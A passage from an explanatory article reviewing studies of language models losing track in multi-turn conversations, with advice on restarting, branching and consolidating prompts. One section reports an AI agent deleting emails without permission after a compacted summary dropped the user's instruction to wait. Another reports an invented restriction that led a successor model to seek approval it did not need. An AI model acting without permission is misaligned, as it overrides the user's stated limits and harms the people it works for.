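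|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 86.9 | 74.8 | 62.8 | 64.8 | 65.0 |
| Arithmetic | 93.6 | 64.1 | 62.0 | 57.3 | 53.0 |
| API calls | 94.8 | 45.6 | 41.5 | 41.8 | 40.9 |
| Database queries | 91.5 | 38.7 | 38.7 | 36.7 | 31.8 |
| All 414 tasks | 91.7 | 55.4 | 51.0 | 49.9 | 47.4 |

Spreading the task over turns lowered accuracy by 36.3 points, by far the largest drop. The newer models also lost accuracy. Across all tasks, GPT-5.6 Luna fell from 93% to 63% and Claude Sonnet 5 from 95% to 61%.

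Code was the exception, with GPT-5.6 Luna going from 96% to 93% and DeepSeek V4 Flash from 98% to 95%. Both stayed at 85% or above in every multi-turn version. Chen and colleagues suggest that recent work on coding assistants may have made models more robust in this kind of conversation, which would fit the improvement on Python in February's rerun. This robustness does not seem to carry over to other tasks, since both models lost 18 to 57 points on each of the other three.

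Harmless clarification lowered the average by another 4.4 points, and all eight models did worse overall. Database scores didn't change on average, but code scores dropped by 12 points. Three models (Claude Sonnet 5, Gemma 4 and one listed as 3.7-Flash) lost between 22 and 31 points each on code, which accounts for more than half of the total loss. The risk of asking a chatbot to explain a requirement therefore depends heavily on the model and the task.

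Compared with the plain multi-turn version, accuracy fell 5.5 points when the user suggested a change and then accepted it, and 8.1 points when the user rejected it. Accuracy also fell when the user suggested the change and accepted or rejected it within a single message, so the number of turns is not the only cause.

### Suggestions that linger

Chen and colleagues describe "mentioned-as-in-effect" confusion, in which a model treats something the user merely mentioned as a current requirement. In one problem, Jairus earns $0.80 per task and Jenny earns $0.50, and each completes 20 tasks. The user suggested raising Jairus's rate to $0.90 and then rejected the idea. GPT-5.6 Luna used $0.90 anyway and reported a difference in earnings of $8 instead of $6. Claude Sonnet 5 made the opposite mistake in a household budget, keeping the car payment at 20% of the paycheck after the user had approved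 21%.

To see how common this was, the researchers looked at tasks that a model had solved in the plain multi-turn version but failed after a suggested change. They included two more small models, for ten in all. After a rejected change, 446 of 748 failures (60%) contained the rejected content. After an accepted change, 201 of 649 (31%) contained the old requirement. These counts include explanations and code comments, so some replies may have mentioned the rejected or outdated content without using it. Even so, the results suggest that rejected ideas often get into the final answer.

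Accuracy fell further with repetition, though the first round caused the largest drop. Across four models, accuracy fell 8.1 points below the plain version after four rounds of clarification, and 20.8 points below it after four rounds of suggesting and rejecting a change. Returning to harmless discussion after a decision didn't restore accuracy, which slipped about 3 more points after four rounds of clarification. Thinking aloud in a chat by trying out and discarding options is probably riskier than what the patient user did in the original study.

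### Why database scores stop near 42%

The database results look odd because five of the eight models scored almost the same in the plain multi-turn version. Each solved 45 or 46 of the 107 tasks (42.1% or 43.0%), even though the five include models as different as the 26-billion-parameter Gemma 4 and Claude Sonnet 5. All five scored above 92% when given complete instructions. Chen and colleagues do not explain why the multi-turn scores are so close.

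Missing details can't fully explain the low scores on the remaining tasks. Some of these tasks may have no reachable answer in sharded form, perhaps because a detail was lost, but Gemma 4's score rose to 64% after the researchers trained it on similar dialogues. The low scores also predate Intent-Eval. In the original study, GPT-4o scored 91.7 on concatenated database instructions and 42.3 on sharded ones, even though its best attempt counted.

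The scoring may contribute. A query has to return exactly the expected result, so one extra column makes it wrong. A model that guesses early which columns the user wants may keep one too many, which a person reading the result would hardly mind. The API-call scores may reflect a similar problem, since the small Llama 3.1 8B scored highest in the plain multi-turn version with 56%, well ahead of GPT-5.6 Luna with 41%. A typical task asks for the areas of three gardens and needs three calls. If a model has already written two of them, it may sensibly reply to the last message with only the third, and a scorer that checks only the final reply will mark it wrong.

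This would also fit a result from Li and colleagues, who found that API-call scores rose in all five models when they blanked out the earlier replies, leaving the models no earlier calls to rely on. Nobody has published a count of such failures, so the explanation remains a guess.

Other tests of newer models show smaller drops. In *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent*, Tack, Laban and Neville (2026) found that when the user revealed details over two further turns, GPT-5.5 fell only from 80% to 76% on database questions and from 99% to 96% on arithmetic, though it fell far more on search tasks. In the database test, the first message already specified what the query should return, and later messages only narrowed the selection.

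They also ran the models with their default reasoning settings. Chen and colleagues capped each reply in a conversation at 4,096 tokens, including the reasoning, and Li and colleagues capped output at 1,000 tokens. These tight limits may have held back newer models that normally reason at length, although o3 and DeepSeek-R1 got lost in the original study even without such limits.

GPT-5.6 Luna's results also suggest that the test setup affects the size of the loss. Luna lost about 30 points on Intent-Eval's four kinds of task, while Li and colleagues measured an average loss of 13.7 points across six. Even if Luna lost nothing on captions and summaries, its average loss on the other four was only about 21 points. The direction of the effect is consistent across these studies, but the 42% is not a reliable estimate of how often real database requests succeed in conversation. The arithmetic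 result, a fall from 94% to 64%, is easier to trust because the scorer only has to compare one final number.

### The strongest models and the untested uses

As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published a comparison of complete and split instructions on GPT-6, Claude Fable 5 or Gemini 4. The code results give some reason to hope that the strongest models will do much better than those tested so far.

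The closest test is *ToolTurns* (2026), a November benchmark for assistants that use tools, which includes Claude Opus 4.8. The model scored 74.7% on opening requests and 68.6% on the second follow-up, which depended on the conversation so far. Both were the highest scores in the benchmark. The researchers warn that the drop cannot be attributed to the conversation alone. The judge, which decides whether each reply is correct, does not see the tool results from earlier requests, so it may be unable to tell where reused information came from.

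The repeat studies by Li and colleagues and by Chen and colleagues show that the effect persists in newer models, but they also reuse the original study's tasks and add no new kinds. Creative writing remains untested. Laban and colleagues left it out because researchers still lack an established way to score it, though a wedding speech whose requirements the user gives one by one would meet all three conditions.

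The study did not test conversations in languages other than English. The translation test used German only as material to translate, so it does not show how models handle a user who explains a task in German or Hindi. It is also unknown whether a model gets lost when someone asks for a poster and then changes the size, colours and wording one message at a time.

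## Starting a new conversation

Laban and colleagues recommend a restart partly because continuing a lost conversation tends to fail, and partly because a model's replies vary by chance, so a new conversation may turn out better. They also note that users of Cursor, a coding program built on language models, recommend opening new chats "whenever they can".

### A clean history and a new draw

Starting a new conversation removes the earlier wrong answers from the context. It also makes the model generate a new reply, which may differ from the last one by chance.

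Starting a new chat can help in two ways, by generating a new reply and by removing the earlier turns. Suppose, hypothetically, that 100 users each state all their requirements in one message, get a wrong answer and spend several turns arguing about it. If they all press the regenerate button, which replaces the last reply but keeps the rest of the chat, 35 get a right answer. If they all paste their original message into a new chat instead, 60 do. Generating a new reply accounts for 35 of those 60 successes, and the clean history accounts for the other 25. The history-replacement experiments made a similar comparison on 40 conversations by one small model, and the clean history helped far more than a rerun.

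The benefit of drawing again is easy to calculate if the attempts are independent. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, then:

Chance of at least one success in k attempts = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If p is 60%, two attempts give a 1 − 0.4² = 84% chance of at least one success, and three give 1 − 0.4³ = 93.6%. Programmers call this pass@k, which *The Debugging Decay Index* (Adnan and Kuhn, 2025) defines as the probability that at least one of k independently generated programs passes all its tests.

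The tests matter because the calculation applies only if someone can pick out the right answer. A user who can't tell which answer is right and takes the newest one still has a 60% chance of being right, however many chats they open. Taking an answer that two out of three attempts agree on is only a little better, because the chance that at least two are right is 64.8%, and wrong answers may also agree.

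Independence is also a generous assumption, because some tasks fail every time. The invented cases that Laban and colleagues use to explain aptitude and unreliability all have an average success rate of 60%, but retrying helps much more in some than in others. The first row of this table is the simple calculation, and the rest apply it to their cases:

| Ten illustrative tasks | One attempt | Two attempts | Three attempts |
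|---|---|---|---|
| All succeed 60% of the time | 60% | 84% | 94% |
| Nine succeed 60 or 70% of the time, one never | 60% | 80% | 86% |
| Three always succeed, five succeed 60% of the time, two never | 60% | 72% | 77% |
| Six always succeed, four never | 60% | 60% | 60% |

Most of the loss in the original study was in reliability, so real conversations should be closer to the middle rows than to the last one. But if the user forgets to mention that the snowballs melt, the answer will probably be wrong in every new chat.

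### Did the study test a restart?

Laban and colleagues advise users to start a new conversation when the chatbot gets lost, but they didn't test this in any of the five kinds of conversation they simulated. They infer the advice from the good results with single messages and from how widely results varied between runs of the same instruction.

One of the five kinds of conversation comes close to testing a restart, though. In the recap condition, the user finished a sharded conversation, then sent a message saying the earlier answers were wrong, listing every requirement and asking the model to try again. GPT-4o scored 76.6 this way on the four right-or-wrong tasks, up from 59.1 without the recap. It scored 90.9 when it received the same requirements as a list in a fresh chat.

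These figures allow a rough estimate of how many failed conversations a restart would have rescued. The simulation stopped as soon as the model gave a correct answer, so only failed conversations reached the recap, which rescued about 43% of them. If the user had instead sent the full list in a new chat after each failure, the combined success rate would have been at least 90.9%, since the list achieves that on its own. That means at least 78% of the failures would have become successes. For GPT-4o-mini, the same calculation gives 32% for the recap and at least 69% for the restart. Both models are old, but the comparison strongly favours starting a new chat over restating everything in the old one.

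Adnan and Kuhn directly tested restarts on programming problems from HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python exercises. Models had up to six attempts at each problem. In the ordinary condition, the model wrote a program and then had up to five chances to debug it in the same conversation. In the other, the researchers wiped the conversation partway through and gave the model only the original problem, with the same limit of six attempts in total.

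They timed the restart by fitting a curve to each model's success at debugging, which usually fell off quickly:

E(t) = E₀ × e^(−λt)

E₀ is the share of problems the model solves at the first attempt, t is the number of debugging attempts, and λ is how fast the benefit fades. The researchers restarted when the curve had dropped by 50% or, in a second version, by 80%. For Llama 3.1 8B, they restarted after one or two debugging attempts.

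| Model | No restart | Restart at 50% drop | Restart at 80% drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 72.6 | 82.3 | 81.7 |
| Mistral Instruct | 54.3 | 62.8 | 57.3 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 16B | 84.1 | 92.1 | 90.2 |
| CodeGemma 7B | 66.5 | 72.0 | 70.1 |
| Granite 3.3 8B | 82.3 | 86.6 | 85.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | 94.2 | 95.1 | 94.5 |
| Phi-4 14B | 93.3 | 93.9 | 96.3 |
| Devstral 24B | 94.5 | 93.9 | 95.1 |
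| Codestral 22B | 89.0 | 88.4 | 91.5 |

The earlier restart raised scores by an average of 4.0 points and the later one by 3.5. The two small declines amount to one problem each. Extra attempts can't explain the gains, because both conditions allowed six. Scores rose even though restarting removed useful information, the error messages from the models' failed programs.

This is good evidence for clearing the history, but the conditions were favourable. The problem statement was complete from the start, and the tests showed immediately whether a program worked. The models were also small. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved every problem within about two attempts, so restarting could not improve its results.

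### Restarting one detail at a time

A new chat has the same problem as the old one if the user again starts with a vague question and adds the details one by one. This repeats the study's sharded condition, though the result may be better by chance.

In *Where Did We Go Wrong?*, Morosini, Sun and Perakis (2026) measured the downside of such a restart. In their main experiment, Llama 3.1 8B played both the guesser and the user in a version of twenty questions, where the guesser tried to identify a hidden animal, food, object or place. After a wrong guess, one strategy restarted the questioning, remembering only that the guess was wrong. Others kept the conversation and checked the model's earlier interpretations with the user one at a time, discarding any that proved false.

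Restarting took 41.8 further interactions on average, while checking took about 22, even in random order. The researchers' method took 8.1. It estimates which interpretation is most likely to have ruled out the right answer.

Restarting did much better when the information was easy to collect again. In a second test, the assistant had to recover requirements such as a hotel's price range and area, and it could ask for each one directly. Restarting took 3.17 interactions, slightly fewer than the simple checking strategies (3.33 to 3.54) but more than the researchers' method (2.63). Restarting should work even better for a user who can paste every requirement into the first message of the new chat.

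### Editing, regenerating, branching and clearing

Most chat products offer options between continuing a conversation and starting an empty one. The options differ mainly in how much of the old conversation stays in the context.

| Action | What stays in the context | Where it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Regenerate | Everything before the last reply | Only the last reply went wrong |
| Edit an earlier message | Everything before that message | The user knows where the trouble began |
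| Branch | Everything up to the chosen point | The user wants to keep the original chat too |
| Compact | A summary written by the model | A long session contains much that still matters |
| New chat or clear | Nothing, apart from memory and standing instructions | The mistakes are spread through the chat, or the task is new |

Regenerating a response is the quickest option, but it leaves any earlier wrong guess in place. GitHub's *Refining messages and reloading responses in Copilot Chat* (2025) describes a version that also lets users edit their messages and switch between the results to compare them.

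Editing an earlier message usually starts a new branch of the conversation and hides the old one. According to Optimizely's *Manage a conversation in Opal Chat*, Opal continues from the edited message and keeps the later messages on the earlier branch, which the user can reach with arrows. Users can edit only their own messages, and an edit carries over only text, so they may have to attach files again. According to Artificial Ideas, Claude's chat works similarly, and the model receives only the branch on screen.

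By April 2026, ChatGPT had restricted users to editing their latest message and retrying the latest response, according to AI Productivity's *ChatGPT Quietly Restricts Message Editing to Most Recent Prompt Only*, which cites OpenAI's help page for GPT-5.3 and GPT-5.4. In the forum thread *Restore the Ability to Edit All Messages in ChatGPT*, users complained that the change had broken their workflows.

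Users can get around the restriction by branching. When Mohitupa asked for such a feature on OpenAI's forum, in *Branching conversations for long-term learning and projects*, a reply explained that ChatGPT's web version already had it. The user picks any earlier point and selects "Branch in new chat", which leaves the original unchanged. According to TechRadar's *ChatGPT has added a great new feature*, the new chat contains the entire conversation up to that point. A branch from the latest reply therefore copies every mistake. To leave the mistakes out, the user has to branch from the last reply before they began.

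Coding assistants offer finer control over what stays in a conversation. In Anthropic's Claude Code, the command /rewind returns to an earlier message and drops everything after it, while /clear empties the conversation. Anthropic's *Using Claude Code* (2026) recommends rewinding over correcting in many cases. If Claude reads five files and then tries an approach that fails, the user can rewind to just after the reading, which keeps the file contents but removes the failed attempt, and tell Claude which approach to avoid. A third command, /compact, has the model summarise the session, which saves the user work but can lose details. The summary could also preserve a wrong assumption, since the same model that made the assumption writes the summary.

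Rewinding a coding session can restore the files as well as the conversation, but Anthropic warns that it doesn't undo changes made by shell commands or most edits by subagents (helper models that work in a separate context). The restored conversation may therefore not match the files. Users who want to keep the failed version can copy it with /branch before rewinding. Users can also reopen a session they have cleared.

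### The ContextBranch experiment

In *Context Branching for LLM Conversations* (2025), Nanjundappa and Maaheshwari tested whether keeping side discussions on separate branches improves answers. They built a tool called ContextBranch and wrote 30 software-engineering scenarios. In each, a developer explained a problem over five or six turns, explored three unrelated topics for three turns each, and then asked a final question about the original problem. GPT-4 answered that question twice, once with the whole conversation in context and once without the side topics.

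A second GPT-4 session scored both answers from 1 to 10 on five criteria, without knowing which was which. With branching, the average score rose from 8.46 to 8.67, or 2.5%. Most of the gain came from focus (8.70 to 9.10) and the use of relevant earlier discussion (7.37 to 7.87). Accuracy barely changed (9.03 to 9.07). Branching improved the answer in 20 scenarios, made no difference in nine and made it slightly worse in one.

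The biggest gains were 13.2%, in two of the scenarios. In one, a small team wanted a practical first step for tidying up 600 lines of tangled code. GPT-4 discussed only the code when the side topics were left out of its context, but when they were included it also talked about moving to another database and adding live notifications.

The researchers also report that branching made the context 58% smaller, but that follows from removing 18 of the 31 messages and doesn't measure quality. The 2.5% figure is weak evidence too. The same model wrote and judged the answers, and the researchers chose plainly irrelevant distractions, whereas a real user often can't tell in advance which tangent will matter. More importantly for the restart advice, the developer in these scenarios explained the problem properly at the start. The experiment therefore tested distraction, which is a different problem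 from a model guessing the requirements wrongly.

### Signs that a conversation is lost

Anthropic's *Best practices* for Claude Code suggests that after two failed corrections of the same problem, users clear the session and write a better prompt that includes what went wrong. The limit comes from the company's experience and need not be exactly two, but it stops people from making more corrections just because they have already made several.

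Some problems that arise in multi-turn conversations are also signs that it's time to start a new one: the answer gets longer with every revision, a requirement the user has dropped keeps coming back, or the model ignores an instruction it followed earlier. Another good reason to start over is that the model apologizes for a mistake and then repeats it.

Challenging a wrong answer often fails to correct it. *Talking to a Know-It-All GPT or a Second-Guesser Claude?* (2026) tested what models do when a user questions a reply in the same chat. On questions that had an answer, Claude stuck with 57 to 59% of its wrong answers and corrected only 12 to 24%, depending on how the user raised the issue. The rest became new wrong answers. DeepSeek kept only 57 to 69% of its correct answers. A model that changes its answer when questioned may therefore be replacing a correct answer with a wrong one.

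### What a new chat loses, and what it may keep

A restart can discard decisions, explanations and half-finished work that the user still needs, along with the bad material. The model may then have to redo some of that work. Anthropic gives the example of writing documentation for a feature that Claude has just built. In a new session, Claude would have to reread the files, which is slower and costs more.

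The new chat also has no record of what failed. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (2026) reports that removing a failed exchange from the history of an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks with tools, exposed a new fault: the agent didn't stop when it should have. It usually helps to tell the new chat which approaches are ruled out, without pasting in the failed attempts.

Some old material can also carry over into a new chat. ChatGPT keeps a memory for each account, separate from any single chat (OpenAI, *ChatGPT release notes*, 2026). Claude Code reads a file called CLAUDE.md at the start of every session, so that project rules carry over. Both features save users from repeating themselves, but they also bring any wrong assumption they contain into the new chat. How often this happens is unknown. If the chatbot repeats an odd mistake in a new chat, it makes sense to check the saved memory.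 In Claude Code, the /memory command shows what the model is using.

### When to stay

A first mistake is rarely a good reason to start a new conversation. Anthropic advises users to say what is wrong, for example that a change altered part of the program that other software relies on, and let Claude adjust only that. If the correction works, the rest of the conversation is still useful.

Staying in the same conversation also makes sense when the history is hard to replace, as it is deep into a single complicated problem. The history-replacement experiments suggested that earlier drafts of a program can be valuable for this reason. Users also have little reason to restart after every answer when their requests are separate, such as a series of unrelated translations.

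Before deciding whether to start a new conversation, a user can ask the model to list the requirements it is working from. The user should check the list personally, because models are poor at finding their own misunderstandings. In tests on Llama 3.1 8B, Morosini and colleagues found that their separate method needed 41% fewer interactions to recover than asking the model which of its earlier interpretations were wrong. If the list contains one error, correcting it may be enough. If it contains several, the user can paste the corrected list into a new chat.

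## Putting all requirements into one prompt

A new chat helps most when its first message contains everything the model needs. This is the best supported of the popular recommendations, because the original study tested it directly. When Laban and colleagues sent all the shards as a list in one message, the 15 models averaged 95.1% of the score they got with the original instruction.

### What a plain list recovers

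Averaging the published scores over the models shows where the list fell short (15 models for most tasks, 13 for summaries):

| Task | Original instruction | List in one message | One detail per message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 72.1 | 65.6 | 50.6 |
| Database queries | 87.6 | 80.9 | 35.6 |
| API calls | 90.0 | 89.5 | 50.8 |
| Arithmetic | 87.1 | 86.2 | 60.4 |
| Table captions | 35.5 | 35.9 | 24.2 |
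| Summaries | 21.9 | 21.0 | 14.0 |

Only code and database queries lost much, about 7 points each. For code, the wording may be the cause. Many of the original instructions were function headers with a formal description, and the list reworded them as casual remarks. A user who has a specification, a table or a function header should probably paste it in unchanged instead of describing it.

The three models that Laban and colleagues single out as small (Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 2 13B and Claude 3 Haiku) kept only 86 to 92% of their original scores. The researchers suggest that small models cope less well with harmless rewording. Size doesn't fully explain the results, since Phi-4, with 14 billion parameters, kept 99% and the larger Llama 4 Scout kept 91%. OLMo 2 did worst with the list, but its 86% was still well above the roughly 50% it kept when the details came one at a time.

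Newer models still do better when all the requirements are in one prompt. The Decoder reported that models from GPT-5 onward score 33% lower when a request is split across messages. If that figure is right, putting the details back into one message would raise an average score by roughly half (1 ÷ 0.67 ≈ 1.5).

### Splitting a request in two

Users might hope that two or three well-filled messages would do nearly as well as one. The scores from the study's side experiment, which delivered the same eight details in one to eight messages, suggest otherwise. A good run here is the 90th-percentile score and a bad run is the 10th:

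| Messages | GPT-4o, good run | GPT-4o, bad run | GPT-4o-mini, good run | GPT-4o-mini, bad run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 81 | 90 | 58 |
| 2 | 87 | 38 | 68 | 23 |
| 4 | 91 | 26 | 74 | 16 |
| 8 | 90 | 19 | 69 | 13 |

The first split accounts for about 70% of the total fall in GPT-4o's scores on bad runs and nearly 80% of the fall in GPT-4o-mini's. Finer splitting made little difference to good runs, but it lowered GPT-4o's score on bad runs from 38 to 19.

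The instructions in this experiment were unusually complex, so half of one can hold as much as an ordinary task. The researchers expect simpler instructions to show a more gradual decline. The experiment doesn't isolate the common case of a nearly complete prompt followed by one afterthought, but it does suggest that cutting a complicated request from six messages to three won't help much.

### How to consolidate a conversation

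In the simplest method, the user copies their own messages into a list, without the model's help, and pastes the list into a new chat. The study's concatenated condition tested almost exactly this. The method works if the user never changed a requirement and each message makes sense alone, as the study's shards did. It fails with messages such as "make it shorter" or "no, the other one".

In messier conversations, users can ask the model to combine the requirements. Laban and colleagues suggest the wording "Please consolidate everything I've told you so far." They didn't test how well models do this, and later experiments suggest that the results depend heavily on the instructions.

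*Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* compared two ways of condensing tasks that had been split across several messages. GPT-4o-mini averaged 53.6 on the four right-or-wrong tasks when it received the details in pieces. A plain summary of the conversation raised the average only to 54.7 and lowered scores on database queries and arithmetic. A rewrite guided by explicit rules raised the average to 73.9, compared with 86.9 for complete instructions. The same method raised GPT-5.2 from 48.5 to 72.6 and DeepSeek V3.2 from 60.8 to 81.9.

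A language model wrote the rules by comparing failed conversations with complete versions of the same tasks. Under these rules, the rewriter collects facts only from the user, ignores the assistant's replies and guesses, leaves the final question unchanged, replaces vague references with precise ones and keeps only the final requirements. The rules came from examples of the same four kinds of task, so they may work less well on others. Even on those four, the rewrites recovered only about 60% of the loss.

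Khalid, Jeyaganthan and colleagues (2025), in *ERGO*, automated the move to a new chat as well. Their software watches how uncertain the model is about each token it writes, using a standard measure called entropy:

H = −Σ p(v) log p(v)

Here p(v) is the probability the model gives to each possible next token v, and H is high when many tokens seem about equally likely. The software averages H over a reply. If the average has risen by more than a set amount since the previous reply, the model rewrites the user's messages as one prompt, and a fresh copy of the model answers it. The conversation then continues from that answer. These are average scores on the four right-or-wrong tasks:

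| Model | One detail per message | With ERGO | List in one message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32.6 | 60.5 | 53.6 |
| Phi-4 | 39.7 | 67.0 | 73.6 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 50.4 | 84.3 | 84.4 |
| GPT-4o | 59.1 | 85.8 | 90.9 |
| GPT-4.1 | 63.1 | 88.5 | 90.9 |

The results are encouraging, but the comparison favours ERGO because the list allowed only one attempt at each task. Khalid and colleagues also took the other two columns from the original study rather than rerunning those conditions. On captions, Llama 3.1 8B did slightly worse with ERGO than without it, which the researchers attribute to the model's difficulty rewriting prompts that contain whole tables.

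A practical version of the procedure for a chat user would be:

1. Ask the model to write one self-contained request in the user's voice. Tell it to use only what the user said, to leave out its own suggestions and calculations, and to give only the latest version of anything that changed.
2. Compare the result with the original messages. Delete anything the user didn't say, add what is missing and settle anything ambiguous.
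3. Attach documents, tables and code in full, since the model may garble them if it has to restate them.
4. Paste everything into a new chat.

The new chat matters because the same list recovers less of the lost performance when the user posts it in the old conversation, as the recap condition showed. For assistants that search documents, *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* found that restating earlier turns brings the full benefit only if the new message also works as a search query.

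### A worked example

In one of the study's arithmetic problems, Josh buys a house for $80,000 and spends $50,000 on repairs, which increase its value by 150%. The solver has to find his profit. The increase is 150% of the purchase price, or $120,000, so the house is worth $200,000. Josh has spent $130,000, so his profit is $70,000.

In the piecemeal version, the user first says that a friend has sold his home and asks about the profit. The purchase price, the repairs and the 150% increase follow in separate messages. Suppose the model writes, after the message about repairs, that the house is now worth $130,000. It may then apply the 150% increase to that figure, which gives a sale price of $325,000 and a profit of $195,000.

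The user suspects a mistake and asks for a consolidation. The model might write:

> Josh bought a house for $80,000 and spent $50,000 on repairs, bringing its value to $130,000. The value then rose by 150%, and he sold it. What was his profit?

This prompt reads well and contains every number the user gave, but it will produce $195,000 again in every new chat because it states the model's guess of $130,000 as a fact. The user can catch this without solving the problem by noticing that none of their messages gave a value after repairs.

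Deleting the guess isn't quite enough. "The value rose by 150%" still doesn't say what the percentage applies to, and the piecemeal version had also lost the original's statement that the repairs caused the rise. A corrected prompt settles both points:

> Josh bought a house for $80,000 and spent $50,000 on repairs. The repairs raised its value by 150% of the purchase price, and he sold it for that new value. What was his profit, after subtracting the purchase price and the repairs?

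A user can make this correction only if they know what the 150% refers to. If they don't, they should say so in the prompt and ask for the answer under each interpretation.

### Leaving out how the decisions came about

A consolidated prompt should contain the final requirements without the discussion that led to them. Chen and colleagues tested this in Intent-Eval with single-message tasks, which rules out any effect of multiple turns.

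In the onion problem, one version of the message said that the chef bought four bags. Another gave the same facts, then added that the chef bought two bags and immediately told the model to ignore that. The right answer was the same for both, but across all tasks and eight models, adding a retracted detail like this lowered accuracy from 91.7% to 84.2%.

To test accepted changes, the researchers compared a message that gave only the final number, two bags, with one that gave four, followed by a suggestion of two and an agreement to it. Accuracy fell from 90.9% with the first message to 85.1% with the second. The changed tasks were hardly any harder than the originals, since models scored almost as well on them when the message stated them directly.

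The averages hide large differences between models. Working out each model's overall loss from its task scores gives:

| Model | Points lost, accepted change | Points lost, rejected change |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 20.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 17.4 | 18.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 6.3 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 1.9 | 1.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | −0.5 (a slight gain) | 2.2 |

The two small models account for almost two-thirds of the average loss from rejected changes. A stray "actually, make that two" is less of a risk with a strong recent model, though GPT-5.6 Luna's code score still dropped from 96% to 83% when the message contained a rejected idea. Tidying the prompt takes little effort in any case.

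For the dinner party, this means writing "a three-course menu for six" even if the user first said eight and considered ten. Some rejections belong in the prompt because they are themselves requirements. If the oven is broken, for example, the prompt has to rule out baked dishes. If the model might reasonably choose a rejected option on its own, the prompt should state the exclusion as a plain rule ("no dishes that need an oven") without mentioning that the model suggested lasagne earlier.

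### What model-written summaries lose and invent

The best evidence on how models condense conversations comes from compaction, in which software replaces a long history with a summary so that the model can keep working. In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied what happens to side constraints, which are instructions about how to do a task, such as "show me the email before sending it".

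In one test, a user asked an AI agent to suggest emails for deletion but not to act until told. In 100 sessions, the agent deleted nothing before the conversation was compacted into a summary. Afterward, it deleted emails without permission in 30 sessions, and in 28 of those the summary had left out the instruction to wait.

In a larger set of tests, the summaries kept an average of 17% of side constraints. The chat histories were mostly around 100,000 tokens long, and some combined more than a hundred unrelated chats. With histories of 10,000 tokens (roughly 7,500 words), retention reached about 90% on one dataset. Consolidating an ordinary chat should therefore lose far fewer constraints, but it may still lose some.

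Models also forget some kinds of requirements more often than others. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) examined real sessions between programmers and coding agents. Compaction dropped instructions about how to work and what not to do about six times as often as descriptions of what to build. Users checking a consolidation should look for those instructions first, because a summary can look complete without them.

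It may help to ask for the constraints separately from the task. Wang and colleagues built a tool that extracts the constraints separately and adds them to the summary, and it kept over 90% of them. Asking the summariser to pay attention to constraints was much less effective, and it still kept fewer than 40% of them on the stitched-together chats. A chat user can imitate the tool by asking for a list of every restriction they have stated, then asking for the consolidated task, and combining the two.

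Invented requirements seem rarer. Chu (2026), in *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?*, looked for restrictions in agents' summaries that the task record did not support. Two AI readers confirmed them in 1.2% of summaries by Qwen3-8B and 2.4% by gpt-oss-20b. The true rates may be higher, because the readers checked only summaries that an automatic filter had flagged.

One invented restriction came from a third model, Qwen3-14B. Its summary included, as a next step, asking for approval to publish a draft on an internal wiki, although the agent was free to publish. The model that took over from this summary asked for approval in all four reruns. When Chu replaced the sentence with neutral filler, the model asked in only one of the four.

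These agents wrote their summaries for themselves, often with nobody checking them, whereas a chat user can read the consolidation before using it. Tack and colleagues tested a closer case. After each turn of a conversation about an arithmetic problem, they asked GPT-5.1 to state what the user currently wanted, and a second model judged the answer. GPT-5.1 was right 98 to 99% of the time when the user had only added details and 96 to 98% when the user had changed some of them. Accuracy fell to 89% after the user switched to a related task once and 82% after two switches. It is therefore most important to check a consolidation when the conversation has moved between tasks.

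### When users find out what they want by talking

Many people can't write a complete prompt at the start because they discover their requirements by reacting to drafts. The dinner host may not think about the budget until a draft menu includes lobster. Laban and colleagues say one attraction of chatbots is that they can help users define and explore what they need.

The simulated user had every requirement before the conversation began, so the study measured the benefit of delivering known requirements together. The one-message results don't count against using a chatbot to work out your requirements, because the study didn't measure what people gain from doing that or how good a first prompt they could have written without it.

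A reasonable compromise is to work out the requirements in one chat and produce the final version in another. The user talks freely in the first chat, treats its drafts as disposable and stops once the requirements have settled. The user then starts a new chat with a single prompt that contains all the requirements. If the first chat produced something worth saving, such as a good opening for a wedding speech, the user can paste it into the prompt and say that it has to stay.

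Nobody appears to have tested this compromise with people. ERGO and the rule-guided rewrites come closest, and both show that a model can do much better with a consolidated prompt than with the original conversation. But their simulated users also knew every requirement in advance. A proper test would recruit people with open goals and compare their satisfaction with the result after one long chat and after two separate ones.

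The indirect evidence for the compromise is mixed. Intent-Eval supports it, because accuracy kept falling in longer conversations as users floated and rejected more ideas, which people often do when exploring. But the results on task switches suggest that a model is most likely to make mistakes when consolidating a wandering conversation. After a long exploration, it may be safer for users to write the final prompt themselves and use the model's version only to check for omissions.

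The first answer in the new chat may reveal another missing requirement. A small correction can go in a follow-up message, but if the requirement changes the whole answer, it is better to add it and rerun the prompt. Editing the original message does this in one step, and it works even in ChatGPT because the only prompt in a chat is also the latest one.

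## Relying on a chatbot for critical information

The advice not to rely on chatbots for critical information in long conversations applies to questions where a wrong answer could harm someone's health, finances or legal position. Many people ask chatbots such questions. *CARE-Bench* (2026), a test of medical chatbots, cites a poll by the health research organisation KFF in which 32% of US adults said they had used AI chatbots for health information in the past year. Of those users, 41% said a major reason was to look something up before deciding whether to see a doctor or other provider.

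Laban and colleagues found a wide gap between good and bad runs, which partly supports the warning. A user sees only one run, and a wrong answer about a drug dose may read as fluently as a right one.

The Microsoft–Salesforce study used analytical tasks, so it doesn't measure how often chatbots give bad medical, legal or financial advice. Someone asking about chest pain also depends on the model's medical knowledge and may not know which facts to mention. Most of the studies closer to this kind of use are medical, so applying their findings to legal or financial questions takes some guesswork.

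### People with a medical decision to make

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised study of whether chatbots help ordinary people decide what to do about symptoms. Each of the 1,298 participants, all UK adults, received up to two of ten scenarios, which ranged from a common cold to a bleed around the brain. They chose one of five actions, from self-care to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions behind their choice. Three doctors had agreed on the right action for each scenario, and four others had listed the relevant conditions.

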